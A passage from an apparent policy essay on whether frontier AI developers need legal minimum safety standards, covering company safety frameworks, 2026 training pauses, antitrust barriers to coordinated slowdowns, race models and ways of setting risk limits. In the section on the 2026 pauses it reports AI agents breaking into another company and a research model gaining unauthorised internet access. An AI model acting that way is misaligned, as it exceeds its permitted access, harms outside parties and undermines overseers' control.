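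To its credit, Anthropic announced the change, gave its reasons and keeps a public record of every revision. It also added duties, including a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In November 2026 it activated part of the policy shortly before selling shares to the public, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), summarising the Financial Times. The policy still affects what the company does, but it no longer requires Anthropic to stop in the case that worries critics most.

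Anthropic largely agrees with its critics about promises. Its policy says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. This would be close to a regulatory floor if the third parties had legal authority and applied a consistent minimum.

### What the evaluations found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises its decisions. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%.

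All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a company had exceeded its own limit. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Most also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", and didn't make clear who could veto a decision.

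The percentages depend heavily on the criteria. All the graders worked at SaferAI, a non-profit, and took the criteria from a risk management framework that SaferAI had helped to develop. They acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement and that low marks may be natural in a young field. They also graded what companies wrote, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0. The finding about risk limits is more reliable than the overall scores because it depends less on how the graders weighted the criteria. It also matters more here, since a minimum standard would have to supply those limits.

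Evidence about companies' conduct is scarcer. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how far they had publicly kept the commitments they made to the Biden White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for securing model weights was 17%. That low score partly reflects secrecy, since a company might protect its weights well without disclosing how, but a promise that nobody outside the company can check gives the public little assurance.

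Some promises are easier to check because they have a date and a defined comparison, which most of the promises in the frameworks lack. Anthropic set a target of January 1, 2027 for building an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards as all the participants in its public reward scheme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it succeeded in October, almost three months early, although this was the company's own assessment.

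### Promises made to governments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a few more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

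The last promise resembles a minimum standard, but each company sets its own thresholds and no one can enforce them. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) cited the company's Preparedness Framework as progress, but OpenAI had first published that framework five months before the Seoul summit. By METR's count, twelve companies had a published framework at the end of 2025, so at least four of the original sixteen had missed the deadline by most of a year. The commitments did lead more companies to write frameworks, a practice that legislators in California and Europe then built on.

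In early June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the government examines frontier models before their release. The order disclaimed mandatory licensing, so a developer could release a model without taking part and break no rule in the order. After the government imposed export controls on Anthropic later that month, developers may have joined the voluntary tests partly to avoid similar controls. A voluntary scheme can work well when officials hold a compulsory power in reserve, but the results then come largely from that power, and the June order set no minimum standard for using it.

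Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the four layers of control that the six companies promised under the White House accord of September 29.

- Internal controls to monitor models during training and deployment, including for hacking and for biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team to check that those controls work and to fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor.
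- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord covers training as well as deployment, so in principle it applies to unreleased models. It goes further than SB 53 by promising an outside audit. As with the Illinois audit, a company with weak controls could still pass, because the one-page text doesn't specify what the controls must achieve. Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law.

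On October 4 Trump also announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around the end of January 2027. The report could recommend binding rules but can't impose them.

### The pauses of 2026

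Companies sometimes slow development when no law requires it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It cited the Hugging Face breach and preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

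OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The framework seems to have partly prompted these restrictions, because OpenAI applied its strictest security to Astra once it had judged that the model might be at the Critical level.

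OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On September 28 it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns raised by its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company interested only in revenue would probably have released the model, at least to some customers. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

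On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei called the delays costly and said no particular safety problem had prompted the change to the training schedule. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for less than two weeks, rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This suggests that investors don't always punish restraint, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

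These episodes suggest that safety promises are more than public relations, but they also show how much each company decides alone. OpenAI decided how long to pause, what evidence it needed to resume, and whether GPT-6.2 Astra was safe enough to replace the model it had shelved. Its rivals didn't have to pause with it. In August, according to Axios, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

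OpenAI's first pause came after its agents had broken into another company. It had focused its closest monitoring on the training and internal uses it considered riskiest, not on every run in which a model could use tools. A minimum standard for containing models during tests could have required wider monitoring earlier, but regulators would have had to foresee the need, which OpenAI had not done despite having far better information than any regulator.

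Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But as thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. Anthropic has just raised $81 billion from investors, which gives it strong reasons to keep believing that it can manage the risk.

### Slowing down together

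Several chief executives have asked for a slower pace across the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued on September 12 that capabilities should advance more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Musk, however, thought that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back public releases would not reduce the risks from companies' internal use of those capabilities.

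Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's to check whether it followed its stated practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed.

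American antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown by AI companies. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a joint promise to slow development could look like such an agreement. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, but that would not guarantee a slowdown. Congress has given joint research ventures only partial protection from antitrust liability. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) had raised the same problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

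Amodei therefore suggested that the government should mediate such talks or waive the antitrust rules for them. Crowell & Moring note that private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination, and that the White House accord, whose signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, might raise similar antitrust concerns.

Critics doubt that these companies should be setting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself, especially under a plan from a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the plan would entrench the largest developers. It also questions the evaluators' independence, noting that Anthropic has hired the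 consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large might make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass its client. According to thezvi, evaluators have also received less access than the companies promised, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property.

In September, Amodei argued for voluntary standards as an interim measure because legislation takes time, but called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow the pace, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. He went further in November, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

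An antitrust waiver would let companies agree on a limit, but it wouldn't make any of them accept one or stop them from leaving when the limit became expensive. The government could attach conditions to the waiver, such as a minimum standard and inspections, but these would bind only the companies that wanted the waiver. If Congress imposed the same limit by statute, the companies would hardly need a waiver, because each would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement with its competitors.

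## The argument from competition for minimum standards

Some chief executives say they would slow down if their rivals did. Answering a question at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) conclude that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if the others do. The argument from competition is that the law should therefore impose what the companies can't arrange among themselves. It has five steps.

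1. Some choices in developing frontier models carry catastrophic risk.
2. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company that caused it.
3. A developer that takes more care than its rivals loses ground to them.
4. So each developer will take more risk than all of them would choose together.
5. A rule that binds all of them removes the penalty for caution.

Competition can push companies into risks that none of them wants. Even if the companies all agreed with one another, they might still accept a risk that the public would refuse, because the public would suffer most of the harm. A pact between developers could therefore end the rivalry but protect the public only as much as the companies chose.

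### A two-company example

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to be careful with their next model or rush it. Each company's profit, in arbitrary units, depends on both decisions.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 7 |
| A rushes | A gets 7, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A does better by rushing, whatever B does. If B is careful, A gets 7 by rushing and 5 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 3 by rushing and 1 by being careful. B faces the same choice, so both rush and each gets 3, although each would have got 5 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful doesn't solve it, because each company gains 2 by breaking the promise whether or not the other keeps it.

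Now suppose a regulator is certain to fine any company that rushes. A fine of more than 2 makes caution the better choice whatever the other company does. With a fine of 3, a company that rushes gets 4 instead of 5 if its rival is careful, and 0 instead of 1 if its rival rushes. Both companies are therefore careful, neither pays the fine, and each gets 5 instead of the 3 they get when both rush. This is one reason a company might ask for regulation of its own industry.

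If the regulator catches half of violations, the fine has to exceed 4 units, because a company will pay it only half the time. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed 20. If each unit were worth $1 billion, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion even if the regulator caught every violation, which is 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

The example leaves out the public. If each company that rushed also caused outsiders an average loss of 10, a race would leave the two companies worse off by 4 in total and outsiders worse off by 20. Neither company would take the 20 into account when deciding whether to rush.

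### How a race erodes safety

There are more than two AI companies, and each chooses how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team gets a random level of ability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team with ability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with ability 1 and safety 0.5, which scores 0.5. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

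Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

If a team that knows nobody's ability, including its own, cuts safety slightly, it becomes more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases occur half the time with two teams and only a fifth of the time with five. The added danger therefore matters less to each team as the field grows, and all of them cut safety further. In equilibrium, each team's safety level is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is enmity and μ is the highest ability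 a team can have. μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows about ability | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between teams would cut the danger from 60% to 20%. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own ability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field.

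Knowledge of rivals increases the danger in this model. When every team's ability is public, the leader chooses the highest safety level that won't tempt the runner-up to undercut it. With enmity at 1, a leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, so disaster is 90% likely.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model has one race, one winner and no laws. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, it also assumes that a disaster hurts all competitors equally. The teams cut corners even though they would lose everything they value in a disaster, so rivalry can make a race dangerous even if harm to outsiders is ignored. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. A minimum standard would act on safety directly. If no team could go below a safety level of 0.9, the probability of disaster could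 not exceed 10%, however many teams took part.

### When regulating a race does harm

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) reached a more qualified conclusion in *To regulate or not*. In their model, teams either follow safety procedures or skip them to work faster, and they tend to copy whichever approach is more successful. A team that skips the procedures may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

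Han and colleagues model teams racing for a very large prize that is close. If skipping safety procedures makes a team 1.5 times as fast and every team skips them, the prize is worth 1.5 times as much per unit of time, but each team keeps its share only if it avoids disaster. When the probability of disaster is below 33%, the teams are better off if they all skip the procedures, because at 33% the expected gain is two thirds of 1.5, or 1, the same as if they all followed them. Above 78%, most teams choose safety on their own. Between those figures, they would all be better off following the procedures, but a team that skips them beats one that doesn't, so skipping spreads. Regulation helps only in this middle range, which the paper calls the dilemma zone. As the number of teams grows, the upper limit of the zone rises until no risk is high enough to make teams choose safety on their own.

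Below 33%, enforcing safety would make the teams worse off. If the prize is far away, safe teams tend to do well without regulation, and a regulator might sometimes improve welfare by encouraging more risk.

This is a useful warning against regulating every race, but welfare in the model is the average benefit to the competitors. Han and colleagues also tested disasters that hit all the racing teams, and the boundaries for a short race did not change. Neither version includes the welfare of people outside the race. Suppose a disaster would harm outsiders 100 times as much as a safe race would benefit the teams. Rushing would then be better overall only if the probability of disaster was below about 0.5%, unless outsiders also gained a lot from the extra speed.

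### Doubts about the size of the risk

The argument fails if frontier development carries no catastrophic risk, and it is much weaker if the risk is remote. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society, but they expect the pace to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers, where progress has been rapid, and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

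Narayanan and Kapoor made a fuller case in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares AI with electricity and the internet. They argued that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, partly because safety is hard to establish. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project quotes this example in its reply to the essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

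Slow adoption protects society from some dangers much better than others. A hospital can avoid the errors of an unreliable model by not using it, but a company can be hacked by a model it never adopted. The Hugging Face breach did not depend on adoption. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) cautions against concluding too much from such an unusual test, but also reports that Switzerland's cyber security agency has confirmed real intrusions by attackers using AI agents, including against operators of critical infrastructure.

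Evidence about the pace of progress is also mixed. According to Daily Maverick, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI-assisted research. The estimate covers one company and well-defined tasks, on which Kapoor and his colleagues already accept that progress is rapid. It doesn't show that AI can run an open-ended research programme, and nobody has yet found a self-sustaining cycle in which AI improves itself.

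The sceptics' case seems strongest against predictions that a superintelligence will soon escape human control. It is weaker against concerns about cyberattacks or biological weapons, which need neither a superintelligence nor wide adoption. To address these risks, Kapoor and colleagues want a broad portfolio of defences, and they think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that controls on the leading developers can provide most of the protection. That is a reason to do more than set minimum standards, and it may be a reason to put less political effort into them.

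### Who bears the harm and who gets the benefit

Any harm beyond a company's value falls on others, as the liability examples showed. An engineered pandemic or an AI beyond human control would also kill the developer's executives and their families, which probably makes the executives somewhat more careful. But a chief executive who accepts a 1% risk to his own life in return for a place in history may be making a bargain that billions of other people would refuse, and they have no say in it.

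A better objection is that outsiders also get much of the benefit. A patient cured by a drug that AI helped discover may gain far more than the developer earns, so companies might develop AI too slowly for the public's good, as well as too recklessly. This is true of the technology as a whole, but less so of a race between close rivals. If one company releases a model three months before a rival would have released a similar one, the public gains three months' use of the model, but much of the company's reward is business taken from the rival. The company's reward for being first can therefore exceed the public benefit of its speed, even if the model itself benefits the public enormously.

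### Whether caution costs ground

Developers have commercial reasons to be safe. Customers want reliable products, an accident can ruin a reputation, and Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced a pause. If safety sold well enough, a careful company in the two-company example might earn 4 instead of 1 against a rushing rival, and 8 instead of 5 against a careful one. It would then earn more by being careful than by rushing, whatever its rival did, and no fine would be necessary.

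Customers pay mainly for safety that benefits them. A business has good reason to pay for a model that won't delete its files. It gains no more than anyone else from a model that won't help a stranger make a virus, and it may even prefer a competitor's model if the filters against biological weapons keep blocking harmless questions. Developers therefore have the weakest commercial incentive to take precautions against catastrophe.

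The companies' conduct supports the same conclusion. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes how Amodei defended his company by listing choices that included aggressive biological filtering, delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The blogger agreed that these choices had required large sacrifices, though he thought other considerations had forced some of them. They show that a company can choose caution, but that it gives something up by doing so. Nathan Calvin, whose criticism prompted Amodei's reply, had cited a comment by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this will treat staying ahead as a safety measure, and its rivals can reason in the same way.

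### Whether rivals can restrain one another

The companies in the table choose once, but real developers watch and respond to one another for years. Suppose A and B face the same choice repeatedly, and each stays careful until it sees the other rush, then rushes in every later round. Rushing first raises a company's payoff by 2 in that round and lowers it by 2 in each round that follows. Both have reason to stay careful if there is always more than a 50% chance of another round. If a company takes two rounds to notice that its rival has rushed, that chance must exceed about 71%. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when companies work in secret or believe the race is nearly over.

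*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches similar conclusions with a more realistic model. Two profit-seeking firms choose their speed at every moment while knowledge of safety advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race if the danger is low, and both hold back out of self-interest, without government intervention, if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

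Rivalry therefore doesn't always lead to a race, and the fourth step of the argument is too strong if it is read as a claim that it does. But the firms in this model care only about their own profits, so they might not slow down even when the danger to the public is far too large. Their ability to cooperate therefore doesn't remove the case for minimum standards.

Other models differ on how much a very large danger would discourage racing. The players in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) race however large the catastrophe would be. This can make sense if a company expects its rivals to cause the catastrophe anyway, since it would then lose the prize by holding back and save no one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma framing and argues that racing is against a competitor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.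 Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If they are right, rivals mostly need to trust one another, and a binding rule can help with that too by letting each company expect the others to be careful.

The earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh shows that without that trust, both companies may race forever, which eventually makes disaster certain. This can happen if a company is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, or if each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop. This result is compatible with the finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. Learning that a rival is close behind tempts the leader to cut safety, whereas a company that learns its rival has stopped gives up less by stopping too.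 Even then, quick detection can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first. A regulator with both models in mind would verify how companies behave and be more careful about publishing how close their capabilities are.

A binding rule removes the disadvantage of being careful only if it covers the main competitors. If the fine in the example applied to A alone, A would be careful and get 1, while B would rush and get 7. A floor limits how far safety can fall, but companies can still compete above it.

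### What insiders say about the race

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports his claim that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He said people at Anthropic had grasped them, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

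Coxon's claims were narrower than many of the headlines. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He told the interviewer quoted in Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it would have to cut corners later. He also said that current models posed no risk of extinction, according to the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Reporter.gr's summary of his Wall Street Journal interview, *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, reports his view that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks without government intervention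 or a coordinated slowdown.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe, and was not clearly on track to have one. Like Coxon, he considered the risk from present models low, and worried instead about a superintelligence produced by AI improving itself.

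Testimony like this is good evidence of what people inside the companies believe and why they carry on. Coxon could observe his colleagues' reasons directly, and those reasons closely match the third and fourth steps of the argument. His evidence that competition has already reduced safety is much weaker, because he said he had not seen this happen at Anthropic, where he had worked for only four months. Anthropic says it prioritizes safety when it conflicts with speed, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

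Coxon's warnings are hard to explain as advertising for the power of Anthropic's products, which is the motive people usually suspect. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. A company also gets little advertising benefit when its head of alignment science admits that it has no plan.

Hubinger's sincerity doesn't make his forecast accurate. His figure is a personal judgement about an event that has never happened, so nobody can check it against past cases. People who worry about AI are more likely to choose his line of work, but those who stay at a frontier developer may be the ones most confident that the danger is manageable, so it isn't obvious in which direction to correct his estimate. It would be unreasonable to write "10%" into a policy on his word alone, or to treat the probability as zero because experts can't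 agree on it.

### Acting on a small or uncertain risk

A probability 100 times smaller than Hubinger's would still be serious. In a world of about 8 billion people, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to 8 million deaths on average. Supporters of a floor therefore say they don't need to prove that the risk is high. Buildings must have fire exits although very few will burn, because the exits cost little compared with the lives at stake.

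The counterargument is that delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, and one more month of testing would halve that chance. The testing would save 5,000 lives on average. If the model would also speed up medical research enough to save 100,000 lives a year, a month's delay would result in about 8,300 deaths, so the model should be released. If the catastrophe would instead kill 100 million people, the testing would save 50,000 lives on average and should go ahead. A low probability of catastrophe is therefore not enough to decide whether to delay a model, and nobody knows the other numbers, or the probability itself, for a real one.

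People do sometimes resist safer technology, as Kapoor and colleagues note of self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. But their point about clinical trials also weakens the case against delay. If a new drug must spend years in trials, discovering it with AI a month later may delay the cure by a month at most, and not at all if there is already a queue for trials. Anyone who expects slow institutions to reduce the dangers of AI should expect them to hold back its benefits too.

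The downside of a floor also depends on what it requires. A long compulsory wait before every release would delay whatever good the models do. Requiring developers to contain models during dangerous tests, or to protect model weights from theft, would take money and computing power but might barely delay benefits such as a patient's treatment. The case for acting on weak evidence is much stronger for rules like these.

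Some opponents accept all this but still think it is too early to legislate. Their objection is one side of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described. A legislature that acts now may require tests that turn out to measure nothing useful, and companies would then spend money on compliance that could have gone to better safety research. Waiting is sensible where mistakes are small and people can learn from them, as with most product failures.

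Waiting is less sensible where the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself, or where AI advances faster than our understanding of its risks. If METR's estimate for Anthropic held across the industry, a year of waiting would now bring as much change on well-defined tasks as two years did before. Regulators also need time to hire specialists and learn how to inspect a developer, and they can't do much of that after an emergency has begun. A legislature could start with the cheaper safeguards and give them an expiry date. Without one, a rule might stay in force after evidence showed it was useless, because auditors would earn fees from it and companies that had already paid to comply would have little reason to want it repealed for newcomers.

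## How much risk a minimum standard should allow

Some safeguards are cheap enough to require even if nobody knows how large the risk is. To go further, a legislature has to decide how much risk developers may lawfully take. It could write that decision into law in at least four ways: set a numerical limit on risk, require certain safeguards once a model shows a dangerous ability, impose a duty of reasonable care, or require developers to get a regulator to accept their safety argument. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants use versions of all four, and they rarely rely on a numerical limit alone.

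### Four sample sentences

Each sentence below could be the core of a statute, though the figures are only examples. The last column applies each sentence to the developer that estimates a 2% chance of catastrophe and plans to release its model anyway.

| Standard | Sample sentence | The 2% release |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | No developer may release a frontier model unless an independent evaluator puts the probability that the release will lead to a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000. | Unlawful, unless the evaluator's estimate is less than a 200th of the developer's |
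| Triggered safeguards | If a frontier model completes the standard simulated network attack in any of ten trials, its developer may not release it until independent testers have tried for 500 hours to bypass its safeguards and failed. | Lawful if the model fails the attack or its safeguards hold |
| Reasonable care | A developer must take reasonable care to prevent its frontier models from causing a catastrophe, and a court may block a release that would breach this duty. | Depends on whether the developer neglected a worthwhile precaution |
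| Accepted safety argument | No developer may release a frontier model until the regulator has accepted its argument, supported by evidence, that the release is acceptably safe. | Unlawful unless the regulator accepts a 2% risk |

Only the numerical limit makes the 2% decisive. The release would become lawful only if an evaluator disagreed enormously with the developer. But evaluators may well disagree that much with one another about probabilities this small, so the choice of evaluator could matter more than the limit.

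The safeguards rule does not depend on the 2% figure. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard that safeguards must meet once that sign appears. Both are easier to check than a probability. But the sample sentence covers only network attacks, so if the developer's 2% came from biological weapons, the release could be lawful with no safeguards.

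Reasonable care, the standard in negligence law, would require the developer to adopt a safeguard that halved the 2% risk if the safeguard cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. A 1% risk would remain, but if no other precaution were worth its cost, the developer could argue that it had taken reasonable care and could release the model. New York's deleted ban on "unreasonable risk" was potentially stricter because it applied to the risk of the release itself, whatever precautions the developer had taken.

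The duty could become more precise without new legislation. Kierans and colleagues argue that courts may already give weight to voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, when deciding what care was reasonable.

Engineers call the argument in the last row a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. An AI developer might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would contain it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. The burden of proof falls on the company, which knows most about the model, and the regulator doesn't have to guess in advance which tests will matter.

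A safety case can also become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers risk this because they build their arguments mainly around tests at the time of release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. Kierans and colleagues cite research on such a failure in Japan, where nuclear oversight before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts behind formal compliance.

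Even a sincere safety case doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. The regulator would have to decide whether a 2% risk is acceptable, and without a published limit its answer might vary from one developer to the next. The European code of practice has a similar step, but there the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable and can release the model without waiting for the regulator. The sample sentence goes further than the code by requiring a licence.

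### Limits in other industries

The figures below for rare disasters come from three regulators: the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *System Design and Analysis* (2024); the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*; and Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

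| Industry | Event | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, United States | One kind of system failure that would normally destroy an airliner | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Nuclear power, United States | Large release of radioactive material from a reactor | 1 in 1 million a year |
| Nuclear power, United States | Prompt death of an average person living near a plant, from a reactor accident | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents |
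| Major industrial sites, Britain | Accident at one site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Work activities, Britain | Death of a member of the public on whom the activity imposes a risk | 1 in 10,000 a year |

Regulators derived aviation's figure from rough assumptions. British officials working on Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They attributed a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems, which gave one per 10 million hours. They later assumed that an airliner had no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and divided this rate equally among them, which gave one per billion hours for each. The calculation starts from an accident record, but frontier AI has no record of catastrophes.

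None of these figures is a binding limit by itself. The FAA's rule is that a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single fault. The 1-in-a-billion figure appears in guidance that lacks the force of law, and a manufacturer that meets it can still fall short of the rule if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The NRC describes its figures as "goals", not limits. In 1987 its advisory committee recommended using the goals to judge whether regulations were adequate, not to make decisions about particular plants.

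HSE also calls its figures guidelines, and a site that meets them must still reduce its risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, said that a company could refuse a precaution only if the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It mentioned ten times the benefit as a possible upper limit. Combining the figures with this duty fills the gap in reasonable care, because the figures cap the risk that remains after all worthwhile precautions. But the guidance also said that HSE did not at the time enforce reductions in risks that were a concern only because many people might die together.

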